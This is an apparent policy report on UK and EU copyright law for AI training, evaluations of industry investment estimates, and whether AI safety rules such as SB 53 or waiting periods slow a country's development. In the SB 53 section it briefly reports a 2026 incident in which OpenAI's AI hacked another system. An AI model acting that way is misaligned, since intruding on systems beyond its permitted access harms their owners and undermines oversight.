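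A win for Getty could make it unlawful to distribute some downloadable models in Britain, but it would not affect chatbots that run abroad. Smith found that British users had downloaded Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions, and that each download would count as an import. She also found, and Getty accepted, that using a model on a foreign server does not count as importing it. British start-ups that download and adapt open models could therefore lose more than the large American companies that sell access online.

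### A German court looks at training in America

Training a model outside a country does not always protect the developer from that country's courts. GEMA, the German music rights society, sued the American company Suno, whose model generates songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the Munich Regional Court found that Suno had infringed copyright in six compositions, partly by copying them for training in the United States.

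The court decided that German law on collecting societies allowed it to hear the claim. It then applied American law to the American copying and spent 30 pages on fair use. Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to take the songs, and the court found that no exception covered this.

The court still judged the training by the law of the country where it took place, so a developer that trains in a permissive country can benefit from that country's rules even in a German court. The court's finding that Suno's model had memorised the songs, and so contained copies of them in Germany, is a greater threat to relocation. Moving the training elsewhere doesn't avoid that problem, because the copies are in the model itself. The British and German rulings are hard to reconcile on this point, though GEMA argued that the songs were in the model and Getty made no such argument about its pictures.

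### What Britain loses and keeps

The UK government knows of no frontier training in British data centres, but people in Britain do help develop frontier models. It explains that gathering data and training on it usually requires copying, while designing a system often does not. Britain can therefore keep researchers, their salaries and their taxes while the computation happens in the United States. The development work done in Britain is the source of frontier AI's £2 billion contribution to the economy.

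Britain loses the income from running and supplying the data centres that would have done the training. It may also lose some smaller projects. About 22% of British businesses that use AI have systems developed in-house, while 44% use ready-made software from outside. In a survey commissioned by Microsoft, 19% of firms said they mined data, and 74% of those considered access to external data essential, which implies that about 14% of the surveyed firms depend on mining external data. Some of that data is licensed or free of copyright, so not all of these firms are at risk.

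Small firms can rent foreign computers too, but they have less money for lawyers to advise them on whether this is legally safe. A firm whose customers insist on keeping their records in Britain may be unable to move its training abroad. The government is uncertain about the effect on fine-tuning and wants more evidence.

It is also unclear how much frontier training Britain would attract with a looser rule. British industrial users pay roughly four times as much for electricity as American ones. Cottier and colleagues estimate that energy makes up 2–6% of the cost of developing a frontier model, so paying four times as much for it would raise the total by 6–18%. The hypothetical licence bill for books and news in the previous section was about a tenth of OpenAI's annual computing budget. The two costs are therefore roughly similar, but licensing has the further difficulty that a developer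 may never find the owners of millions of web pages.

Britain's shortage of computing capacity is probably a larger obstacle than the price of electricity. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public supercomputer, opened in 2025 with 5,448 AI chips. A year earlier, xAI had started its Colossus data centre in Tennessee with 100,000 chips. A developer that wanted to train a frontier model in Britain would first have to build a large enough data centre.

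Each of these obstacles might be enough on its own to keep frontier training out of Britain. If so, removing only one would change little, and we can't say how much of the lost training each one causes. The government thinks a broad copyright exception could in theory lead to a frontier model being trained in Britain, but only if other barriers, such as energy costs, were also reduced. It expects the exception to help mainly British developers unless other countries tighten their laws, because international developers can already train under looser laws elsewhere.

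The British government may already be adapting its policy to training abroad. Pinsent Masons' *The UK AI policy pivot signalled by new copyright reports* (2026) interprets recent government statements as a shift from training models in Britain to using models trained elsewhere. The government also has no plans to change the law on importing such models.

### Rules that follow the model

Developers cannot avoid a market-access rule, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, by training abroad. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has needed a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs. According to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the model was trained.

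A developer that ignores European opt-outs when copying works in California risks action by the regulator for breaking the AI Act. American law still governs the copying, and the duty does not make it an infringement of European copyright.

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers meet the Act's requirements. In its copyright chapter, signatories promise to:

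- obey robots.txt;
- respect paywalls and other technical barriers;
- keep their crawlers away from known pirate sites;
- take steps to prevent infringing output;
- give rights holders somewhere to complain.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate their compliance another way.

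Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, restrict a model's sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

Whether a developer stays in a market depends on what compliance costs and what the market is worth. A developer would need about 6% more computation, by the Chinchilla formula, to make up for the text lost to the opt-outs of January 2025. A company that spends $500 million on training runs would pay $30 million more, which a leading developer could probably recover from European customers. The market-access rule that Britain has considered would cost far more, because it would require licences. If licences for books and news alone cost $4.9 billion in the first year, many developers might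 prefer to leave Britain, since its market is much smaller than the EU's.

The UK government takes this risk seriously, but noted in March 2026 that developers had not withdrawn models from the EU in response to its transparency rules. The Commission could not impose fines until that August, so developers' behaviour since then is a better test of the rules.

### Products that arrived late

Companies have certainly delayed AI products in Europe. The table gives five well-known cases.

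| Product or activity | Start elsewhere, or planned start | Start in the EU | Delay | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Talks with privacy regulators |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Europe's complex regulatory system |
| Meta's training on European users' public posts | June 2024 (planned) | May 2025 | 11 months | A request from Ireland's privacy regulator |
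| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that handle images | September 2024 | Not by April 2025 | At least 6 months | Unpredictable European regulation |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | The EU's competition rules for large platforms |

Meta's Llama models are the closest case to a withdrawal. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would not offer the EU its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The licence for Llama 3.2 then excluded individuals and companies based there, although they could still use products that others had built with the models. Llama 4 came with the same restriction in April 2025. The UK government cites the case as an example of what a market-access rule could cause.

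But copyright is an unlikely explanation for Meta's decision. Its complaint concerned privacy law and training on Europeans' data, and it planned to release the models in Britain, where copyright law is stricter on commercial training than in the EU. The wording of privacy law can't explain why Meta treated the two differently either, because Britain's law is almost identical to the EU's. Meta said it faced less uncertainty from British regulators.

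In June 2024, Meta paused its plans to train on users' posts in both Britain and the EU. It announced a restart in Britain that September but didn't begin in the EU until May 2025. The two places had nearly the same rules, so the difference in delay was probably due to how their regulators worked. Developers may care more about how soon a regulator answers than about how strict the law is.

Europe also fell less far behind than these delays suggest, because most Europeans could use ChatGPT while Bard was unavailable, and companies that couldn't download Llama's image models could choose others. A delay sets a country back much more if every leading developer stays away at once, which none of these rules has caused.

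### How relocation appears in national statistics

When a developer moves its training abroad, its home country can seem to lose much more than the world does. Suppose Norland's developers release 10 models a year and Sorland's release 20, all trained at home. Norland then bans unlicensed training, and its developers train 4 of their 10 models in Sorland instead. The models are as good as they would have been without the ban, and they are released no later.

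| What researchers count | Norland | Sorland | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models by place of training | 10 → 6 | 20 → 24 | 30 → 30 |
| Models by home of the developer | 10 → 10 | 20 → 20 | 30 → 30 |

Norland's companies still own all ten of their models, and AI development as a whole has not slowed. But if researchers count models by where they were trained, Norland has lost four of the ten, or 40% of its output. A difference-in-differences calculation that compares Norland with Sorland would double the loss to eight models, because Sorland gains the four that Norland loses.

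Counting by the developer's home has the opposite weakness, because it shows no change even though Norland has lost the data-centre work for four models. Stanford HAI counts notable models by a similar rule, so if British laboratories had only rented computers in America, their models would still count as British. Renting computers abroad therefore can't explain the fall in Britain's share.

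## Do the claims made by companies and governments hold up?

Many of the best-known claims about copyright and AI come from organisations that would gain or lose money if the law changed. Some of these claims are partly right, but the main estimates of what Britain loses without a commercial exception result mostly from the assumptions used to produce them. The rights holders who criticise those estimates haven't shown that an exception would bring no growth.

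### What OpenAI and Google told governments

In March 2025, OpenAI and Google sent advice to the White House, which was preparing an AI Action Plan to keep the United States ahead. OpenAI warned that if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data while American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

Chinese developers have indeed trained on whatever they could get, although their copyright statute appears to forbid much of it. But American companies without fair use could still buy licences, use text that is out of copyright, or train in Japan. By the Chinchilla formula, a developer that lost half its training text would fall about nine months behind. Licences for books and news might cost a tenth of OpenAI's annual computing budget. Either the delay or the expense could matter in a close race, but neither would end it. OpenAI's prediction becomes more plausible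 if developers lose more than three-quarters of their text, because by the formula they could not then make up the loss. That would happen only if most copyright owners refused or could not be found, and developers could not train abroad.

Google argued that fair use and text and data mining exceptions spare developers long and unpredictable negotiations without significantly affecting rights holders. Its point about negotiations is well founded, since finding the owner of an old book can cost 20 to 50 times as much as scanning it. The claim about rights holders is doubtful, because uploads to Unsplash fell by about 20% after the site released images for AI training, and Judge Chhabria thought that large numbers of machine-written books could reduce sales of books written by people.

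In December 2023, OpenAI had also argued in evidence to a House of Lords committee that nobody could train the leading models of the day "without using copyrighted materials". The UK government quotes this in its assessment of copyright reform. The claim is almost certainly true, because copyright covers nearly everything written in living memory, including Wikipedia. But licensed text is copyrighted too, so it doesn't follow that developers must copy without permission. The Comma models, trained only on text that anyone may use, matched Meta's small models from 2023. Nobody has published a frontier model trained that way, so we don't know whether it is possible.

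### Where British models are trained

In Britain, the technology industry's arguments are mostly about where companies will train their models. *Permission to learn*, by the think tank Onward, argues that copyright law pushes developers to countries such as the United States, Japan and Singapore. The trade association techUK (2026) believes that clearer rules on data mining would attract investment.

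British law gives developers a reason to leave, but they might not return if the law changed, because electricity in Britain would still be expensive and large data centres would still be scarce.

Even CCIA, a technology industry association that campaigns for an exception, expects British law to affect Britain's share of AI work much more than the speed of progress. In *AI and Copyright*, a briefing on how to assess reforms, it says British policy is more likely to affect which models companies offer in Britain than the overall pace of AI development. It also says it is "not credible" for Britain to decide the global path of AI.

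### How Europe Economics got its billions

CCIA commissioned the consultancy Europe Economics to estimate how much investment Britain would lose without a commercial mining exception. Its answer for AI was $1.1–2.4 billion in 2025, or 17–38% of all British AI investment. It reached this figure in four steps:

1. It took a forecast of $320 billion for worldwide AI investment in 2025.
2. It assumed that 67.5% of this, or $216 billion, depended on mining public data. The percentage is the average answer in a survey.
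3. It assumed that Britain, with an exception, would keep its 2% share, or $4.3 billion.
4. It estimated Britain's 2024 figure in the same way, at $3.2 billion. Without an exception, it assumed, investment would either stay at that level or fall by 40%, to $1.9 billion.

We can write the whole calculation as one formula, in billions of dollars:

loss = 0.02 × 0.675 × (320 − k × 235)

Here 235 is worldwide AI investment in 2024, and k is the ratio of Britain's affected investment in 2025, if there is no exception, to its affected investment in 2024. Europe Economics chose values of 1 and 0.6 for k, but other values give very different losses.

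| Affected investment without an exception | k | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 36%, as in the rest of the world | 1.36 | None |
| Grows by 20% | 1.2 | $0.5 billion |
| Stays the same (Europe Economics' lower estimate) | 1 | $1.1 billion |
| Falls by 40% (its upper estimate) | 0.6 | $2.4 billion |

The first two rows are plausible, because Britain's AI sector grew 79% a year between 2022 and 2024 without an exception. Europe Economics responds that investors may have come to Britain expecting the law to loosen, and would leave if the government formally refused. That could happen, but the consultancy has no measure of how many investors were counting on a change.

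The 40% fall comes from the same survey, in which the pollster JL Partners questioned 500 developers, investors and others in British AI. It asked them what proportion of the tasks in an AI investment would still take place in Britain if firms could not train on public data without risking a breach of copyright. The average answer was 59.6%, and Europe Economics treated the remaining 40% as lost investment.

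This estimate has two problems. The respondents were estimating tasks, but some tasks, such as writing code, cost far less than others, such as building a data centre. The question also roughly describes the law Britain already has, so some respondents may have been thinking of work that companies already do abroad, which Britain can't lose again.

Of the survey's respondents, 66% also expected projects to move abroad if other countries protected data mining and Britain didn't. They faced no consequences if this prediction was wrong, and many would benefit from an exception for data mining. In the separate survey of AI start-ups that the UK government cites, just over 10% named regulation as a reason to relocate.

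Even the starting figure for 2024 is an estimate. Europe Economics took $235 billion from a growth curve it drew between $93.5 billion in 2021 and the $320 billion forecast for 2025. The UK government cites £197 billion for 2024, about $262 billion at Europe Economics' exchange rate. With that figure, the lower estimate of the loss drops from $1.1 billion to $0.8 billion.

The consultancy adds a loss of $0.3 billion for scientific research, law, finance and medicine. For this estimate, it assumed investment would grow by 3–5% with an exception and not at all without one. Most of this loss is in scientific research, although Britain already has an exception for non-commercial research.

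### Checking the billions against Cablevision

Europe Economics compared its result with the Cablevision study, which estimated that one American ruling added $728 million to $1.3 billion to investment in cloud companies. Europe Economics used four multipliers to convert that estimate into a figure for Britain in 2024.

| Adjustment | Multiplier | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| From two and a half years to one | 0.4 | $291 million | $520 million |
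| From the American economy to the British | 0.12 | $35 million | $62 million |
| From 2011 to 2024 | 8.2 | $287 million | $508 million |
| From venture capital to all investment | 5 | $1.4 billion | $2.5 billion |

The result is close to $1.1–2.4 billion only because the last two steps multiply the earlier figure by 41 (8.2 × 5). The factor of 8.2 assumes that the effect of a ruling grows by 17.56% a year for 13 years, in line with venture capital. The factor of 5 assumes that venture capital is a fifth of cloud investment, and Europe Economics gives no source for that share. If the effect grew by 10% a year and venture capital were half of cloud investment, the result would be $0.2–0.4 billion.

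The Cablevision figure is itself uncertain. If American cloud investment would otherwise have grown at the European rate, the ruling added only $185 million, which becomes about $0.4 billion when the consultancy's own multipliers are applied.

A second check uses rulings against online recorders in France and Germany. An early version of the Cablevision research attributed $87 million in lost investment to these rulings, which Europe Economics converts to $575 million a year for Britain, about half its own lower estimate. But the main model in that research gave a loss of only about $19 million, which would convert to roughly $130 million a year for Britain.

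Europe Economics admits that its method is rough but concludes that its estimate is probably of the right order of magnitude. These checks can give anything from about $0.1 billion to $2.5 billion depending on the assumptions, so they provide very little support for that conclusion.

### Two more models

Public First, a research company, estimated for Microsoft how much AI could add to the British economy in 2035 under different copyright rules. The estimate was £510 billion with a full exception, £450 billion with an opt-out and transparency requirements, and £290 billion if developers needed a licence for all copyrighted content. The lowest estimate is £220 billion, or 43%, below the highest.

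None of Public First's four scenarios is labelled as current law, and the strictest goes well beyond it. In that scenario, the latest models reach Britain later than they reach the EU, and existing models work less well even for routine tasks. British firms can now use models trained abroad as soon as developers offer them, so the £220 billion can't be the cost of leaving the law alone. It also exceeds £140 billion, the highest OECD-based estimate of everything AI might add, although that estimate is for 2030 and Public First's is for 2035. Public First expects licensing income to rise as the rules get stricter, but leaves that income out of its estimate.

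Public First also surveyed 1,000 businesses. Of those that use specialised data mining tools, 77% expected to become more competitive if Britain kept pace with the United States in AI. The question was about access to data and technology, so firms could agree without having any view on copyright. Among life sciences companies, the biggest obstacles to more data mining included a lack of skills and models whose results are hard to explain.

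Europe Economics and Public First describe one result from CCIA's survey differently. Europe Economics reports that 76% of respondents thought the AI sector would probably reconsider whether Britain was competitive if it had no exception. Public First says the respondents themselves were likely to reconsider Britain, which is a stronger claim because people may expect others to reconsider without planning to do so.

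The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, estimated what copyright might cost Britain by comparing AI investment in the United States with investment in Britain and the EU, which it treats as more restrictive. According to CCIA's *Oliver & Ohlbaum’s attack on UK AI sector research* (2026), the estimate "assumes removal of other capability constraints", so it applies only if energy, computing power and other obstacles no longer matter. CCIA defends this assumption on the grounds that the government planned to remove such obstacles. Because of the assumption, the estimate is useful as an upper limit, but not as a forecast.

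The comparison also fits poorly with CCIA's argument, because CCIA counts the EU among the economies with more supportive rules than Britain's. If European investment is still far below American investment, an exception like the EU's may not achieve much.

### The rights holders' case

The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, takes the opposite view. Its chief executive, Owen Meredith, said there was "no evidence" that a new mining exception would stimulate growth or bring AI investment, according to InPublishing's *NMA welcomes report*. Meredith was responding to a report by Cambridge academics, but their finding was narrower and did not concern AI investment. The report's lead author said the business case "has yet to be made" for an opt-out system that would help the creative industries grow (University of Cambridge, 2025).

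Some evidence suggests that looser rules help technology companies, so it is too strong to say there is "no evidence". After the Cablevision ruling, investment shifted towards cloud companies in the states where the ruling was binding, and Peukert found more AI patents and start-ups in countries with broad copyright exceptions. Neither result shows how much Britain would gain.

In March 2026, the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum reviewed the three industry studies for the News Media Association and two publishing organisations. The review, as summarised in the News Media Association's *Big Tech ‘Fantasy Economics’*, makes several good points. None of the studies measures what creative companies might lose or shows that copyright matters more than skills, energy or computing power. A government that relied on them could mistake a transfer of money from British publishers to American technology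 companies for growth.

The review's other criticisms are weaker. According to the review, all three studies treat copyright as the main constraint on AI. But as CCIA points out in reply, Europe Economics starts from Britain's existing share of investment, which already reflects energy prices and other problems. The review also objects that the studies do not meet the standards of the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising policies. Officials need a full appraisal before they change the law, but a study of a single effect can still contribute to one.

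The rights holders give no estimate of their own to support Meredith's warning of "catastrophic consequences" for the creative and media sectors. They point out that the creative industries contribute £146 billion to the economy. But according to the UK government, £62 billion of that comes from IT, software and computer services, a category that includes AI developers. The part that an exception might harm is therefore much smaller.

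Both sides also overlook how training abroad weakens their own argument. CCIA argues that a British exception would not reduce licensing, because developers can already train elsewhere without a licence. If so, an exception would also do little to improve the models available in Britain. Its benefits would be mostly local, such as work for data centres and easier training for small firms. Rights holders expect an exception to do great harm, but if foreign developers already use British works without paying, an exception can't take away much of the rights holders' income. An exception would matter more to both sides if other countries started requiring licences.

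CCIA also observes that every licensing deal in the review involves at least one American organisation, which suggests that licensing can coexist with fair use. But the companies signed these deals while American courts were still deciding how far fair use extends. Some may have paid to avoid a lawsuit, and a clear exception would remove that reason to pay.

### What Britain decided

On 6 March 2026, a House of Lords committee urged ministers to rule out any copyright exception, including one for "commercial research", according to the News Media Association's *NMA Welcomes Lords Select Committee Report On AI And Copyright* (2026). The government published its own assessment 12 days later. It no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out, which it had earlier favoured, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its (previously) preferred proposal on copyright*.

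The UK government did not choose another option or estimate costs and benefits in monetary terms, because the evidence and foreign law were changing too quickly. It calls British copyright law a "significant constraint" on training competitive general-purpose models in Britain, but only one of several challenges for the AI sector. It considers a broad copyright exception the best option for AI companies and expects it to cause some harm to creative companies, but cannot say how large the benefit or the harm would be.

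Public opinion is of little help in deciding which claims are right. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* notes that most responses to its consultation sided with rights holders and the creative industries, but many of these repeated or built on template letters.

Copyright seems to matter less to businesses that use AI than to those that train it. In one official survey, 3% of firms named regulation as a barrier to adopting AI, and 37% of those, or about 1% of all firms, mentioned copyright risk. In another government survey, 28% said that regulation, including data protection, prevented them from adopting AI, but the main barriers were that firms saw no need for it or lacked the skills. These results differ too much for either survey to give a reliable figure for the effect of regulation. The surveys also can't measure effects that firms don't notice, such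 as a British product that nobody developed because training it was too risky.

The government separately commissioned a cost-benefit analysis for the years up to 2035 but has not published it. Towse, an economist who had a minor role in it, explains that stronger copyright leads to slower growth in this kind of analysis because forecasters expect AI to grow faster than the creative industries.

The result therefore depends heavily on the forecast. At the government's forecast growth rates of 10% to 40% a year, the AI sector would grow from about £12 billion in 2024 to between £34 billion and £480 billion in 2035. The lower figure is less than a quarter of what the creative industries contribute today, and the higher is more than three times as much.

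### Australia's refusal

Australia considered a similar exception in 2025. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, raised the idea in August, and technology companies argued that it would attract investment. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled it out in October, and the government asked an expert group to consider a paid licensing system instead.

Researchers could use this decision to test the claim that a formal refusal drives investors away. Australian law stayed the same, so only expectations changed. If Europe Economics is right about the 40% fall, Australian investment in AI that relies on data mining should have dropped after October 2025 compared with investment in similar countries.

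Nobody appears to have made that comparison, but at least one large investor did not leave. In December 2025, OpenAI signed a preliminary agreement with the Australian company NextDC for a data centre in Sydney expected to cost about A$7 billion. The agreement is weak evidence about the effect of copyright law, because OpenAI could use the data centre to serve customers without training any models there.

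### Verdicts on the main claims

| Claim | Who makes it | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models need copyrighted material | OpenAI | Supported | Copyright covers almost all recent text, including licensed text |
| Leading models need unlicensed material | People who read OpenAI's claim broadly | Untested | Small models can do without it, but nobody has published a frontier model that does |
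| The AI race is over if America loses fair use and China has free access to data | OpenAI | Unsupported | Likely delays are weeks or months, and developers could buy licences or train abroad |
| Exceptions spare developers long negotiations | Google | Supported | Finding owners can cost far more than copying their works |
| Exceptions do not significantly affect rights holders | Google | Untested | Unsplash lost uploads, but nobody has measured the wider effect |
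| Copyright discourages frontier training in Britain | Onward, UK government | Supported | Training usually needs licences there, though energy and computing power are also obstacles |
| Britain loses $1.1–2.4 billion a year without an exception | Europe Economics | Unsupported | The figure follows from assumed growth rates and a survey |
| Strict rules would cost Britain £220 billion in 2035 | Public First | Unsupported | The strictest scenario assumes late and weaker models, and the total omits licensing income |
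| An exception would greatly increase investment if other barriers disappeared | Centre for British Progress | Untested | The other barriers are still there |
| A formal refusal drives investors away | Europe Economics | Untested | Australia's refusal could test this, but nobody appears to have compared its investment with other countries' |
| An exception would bring no growth | News Media Association | Unsupported | Flaws in the industry's estimates don't show that the gain is zero |
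| An exception would be catastrophic for creative industries | News Media Association | Unsupported | It gives no estimate, and developers can already train abroad |

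## What does the evidence imply for claims that safety rules would slow a country?

Opponents of AI safety rules often argue, like opponents of data limits, that the rules will burden a country's developers and let foreign rivals overtake them. The evidence on data limits is a reason to ask for proof of that claim. But we can't use it to estimate how much a safety rule would slow a country, because a developer can often find a substitute for missing text but not for a compulsory test or waiting period.

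### The competitiveness argument

In November 2026, President Trump told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by Business Standard, quotes him as adding that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". But *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), from Hürriyet Daily News, has "globalist" instead of "robust", which would limit his objection to international rules. It also reports that Trump has warned international governance could hold America back in its race with China.

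According to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*, Vice President Vance told the EU in 2025 that it was "late to the race" because of its digital rules. ANSA (2024) quotes Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, as saying of Europe's privacy and AI laws, "we are killing our companies".

The argument has four steps, which it shares with the argument against data limits.

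| Step | Limits on training data | Safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Licences, or more computation to make up for lost text | Tests, reports, security, outside evaluators |
| Delay | Time to find owners or replace the text | Time to run the tests, plus any waiting period |
| Relocation | Developers copy and train abroad | Developers move research abroad or withhold products |
| Gain to rivals | Foreign developers keep using the text | Foreign developers skip the tests and the wait |

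### Lessons from the data dispute

Claims that safety rules would slow a country need evidence of a measured effect. Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness cites a survey in which more than 60% of EU companies saw regulation as an obstacle to investment (Kirkwood, 2024, *Draghi's European Competitiveness Report*). Like the surveys about copyright in Britain, this one records opinions and doesn't measure how much investment Europe lost. The report also notes that 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 reached a value of $1 billion, and that 40 of them moved their headquarters abroad. But the AI Act became law only in August 2024, so it can't explain those moves, and Draghi emphasises American venture capital and the larger American market.

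Late product launches need the same scrutiny. The German internet industry association eco points out that Spotify launched its AI DJ in North America in February 2023 but not in Sweden, its home country, until that August, a year before the AI Act became law. Technology companies appear to have delayed some later AI features in Europe partly because of the Act, but privacy and competition law also contributed to several of the best-known delays.

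It also helps to check who paid for an estimate and who would gain from it. Amazon, Microsoft and several European regulators supported work on *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026), although the paper recommends neither general deregulation nor more rules for their own sake. Supporters of safety rules have interests too. Anthropic has proposed a federal safety law, and a company of its size could afford to comply more easily than a new competitor.

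A rule can also delay AI development worldwide without making any country less competitive. Suppose Norland's best model is eight months ahead of Sorland's. If Norland alone adopts a rule that delays its developers by two months, it becomes less competitive because its lead shrinks to six months. If both countries adopt the rule, Norland keeps its eight-month lead and the whole world gets the next model two months later.

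Developers can avoid a rule about training more easily than a rule about sales. The AI Act's safety duties, like its copyright duty, apply to any model sold in the EU. A safety rule about what companies do inside their laboratories might be easier to avoid, because a company could move the research abroad.

### Why the size of the effect does not carry over

The estimated two-week delay from losing 8% of the training text assumes that a developer can compensate with more computation. A developer can also spend more money to speed up safety tests, but not to shorten a 60-day waiting period.

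A safety rule can also stop a product completely. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. Customers lost access to Anthropic's models for those 20 days, even if Anthropic spent little on compliance.

Other safety rules may slow a country far less than limits on training data. Removing text might make a model worse, but publishing a safety plan doesn't. Some rules could help a country stay ahead. For example, a law that makes developers protect their model weights will make it harder for foreign rivals to steal a model instead of training their own.

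Safety rules vary too much for a single estimate of how much they slow a country. According to The Decoder, the law Anthropic proposed would require a published safety framework, a risk report at least every six months, incident reports within 15 days, an independent evaluator and security measures. It would also let the government block risky models. The reports would mostly take up staff time, while a blocked model could cost a company months of sales.

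### What the first safety laws cost

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment gives the best-known official estimate of the cost of the EU's AI Act. For a high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, it put compliance at €6,000–7,000 and verifying compliance at another €3,000–7,500, for a total of 5–9% of the system's value. The estimate covers high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, but not the duties on general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later. It is therefore of little use for estimating the Act's cost to a frontier developer.

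AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that the US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. In 2025, Will Rinehart, also at AEI, asked several language models to estimate the work required by New York's bill, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours. At $150 an hour, the highest estimate comes to about $420,000, or 0.004% of what Anthropic spent in 2025. Language models are a weak source for such a figure, and New York later changed the bill. But even if the true cost were 100 times as high, it would be less than half a per cent of Anthropic's spending.

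California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it largely spares start-ups. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design and disclose their own safety practices, while government bodies check what the companies say. The paper also reports that AI made striking advances, from mathematics to coding, in the year after the law passed.

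This progress shows that the law did not stop frontier development, but the law may still have affected its pace, because we don't know how fast Californian developers would have advanced without it. We also can't easily find a comparison group, because the law covers nearly all the leading American developers. New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027, so we can't yet observe how developers respond to it.

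By March 2026, developers had not withdrawn models from Europe over the AI Act's transparency rules, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, so it seems to have found the safety commitments easier to accept than the copyright ones.

A law may impose little burden because it requires little. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before he signed SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the narrower law did not cover a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI hacked another system. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, considers that gap a mistake. The light burden of SB 53 is therefore poor evidence of how burdensome a stricter law would be.

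### One company's pause and a rule for all

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers the estimate slightly too low, but dangerous capabilities would still be postponed by far less than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues.

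Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

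| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, repeated | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, repeated | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait, repeated | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
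| 60–90-day wait, repeated | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait, repeated | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A rule's stated length is a poor guide to its effect. The six-week pause delays development by only about 5–7% of its length, while a 60-day wait delays it by more than twice its length because the wait applies again to each new model. Developers keep working with their previous model during each wait, which limits the delay. All these figures are very uncertain, and because they come from the same forecasting model, the agreement between the two sets of estimates is not independent confirmation.

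We can't use the two or three days to predict the effect of a national rule. Suppose two companies in Norland would reach the same capability, one in January and the other in February. If the first pauses for two months, the second still gets Norland there in February, one month late. If a law delays both companies by two months, Norland gets there in March. A company can also pause when it is convenient and resume when it likes, whereas a law applies even when compliance is expensive.

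In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. A national law removes the pressure from domestic competitors, which must comply too, but not the pressure from other countries. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. Lifland thinks that making AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

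### Draghi and Bradford on Europe

In the wider dispute over why Europe has so few leading technology companies, Draghi's report partly blames regulation. It counts about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. It also objects that the AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computation, which some leading models already exceeded in 2024. But the threshold is meant to catch the most powerful models, so the fact that some exceed it doesn't by itself show that it is too low. Draghi also calls the aims of Europe's privacy and AI laws praiseworthy, according to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, and directs much of his criticism at their complexity and overlaps.

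The legal scholar Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, accepts that Europe is behind. European companies make up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, compared with 73% for American ones. But she attributes the gap mainly to four other causes:

- a market divided by language, culture and national law;
- a shortage of capital for growing companies;
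- bankruptcy laws that punish failure;
- immigration policies that attract too little foreign talent.

Draghi and Bradford agree about Europe's divided market and shortage of capital, but they disagree about how much Europe would gain from loosening its rules alone. Draghi argues that limits on storing and processing data make it harder to build large training datasets. Bradford replies that the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, probably helps innovation because without it companies would face 27 different national approaches.

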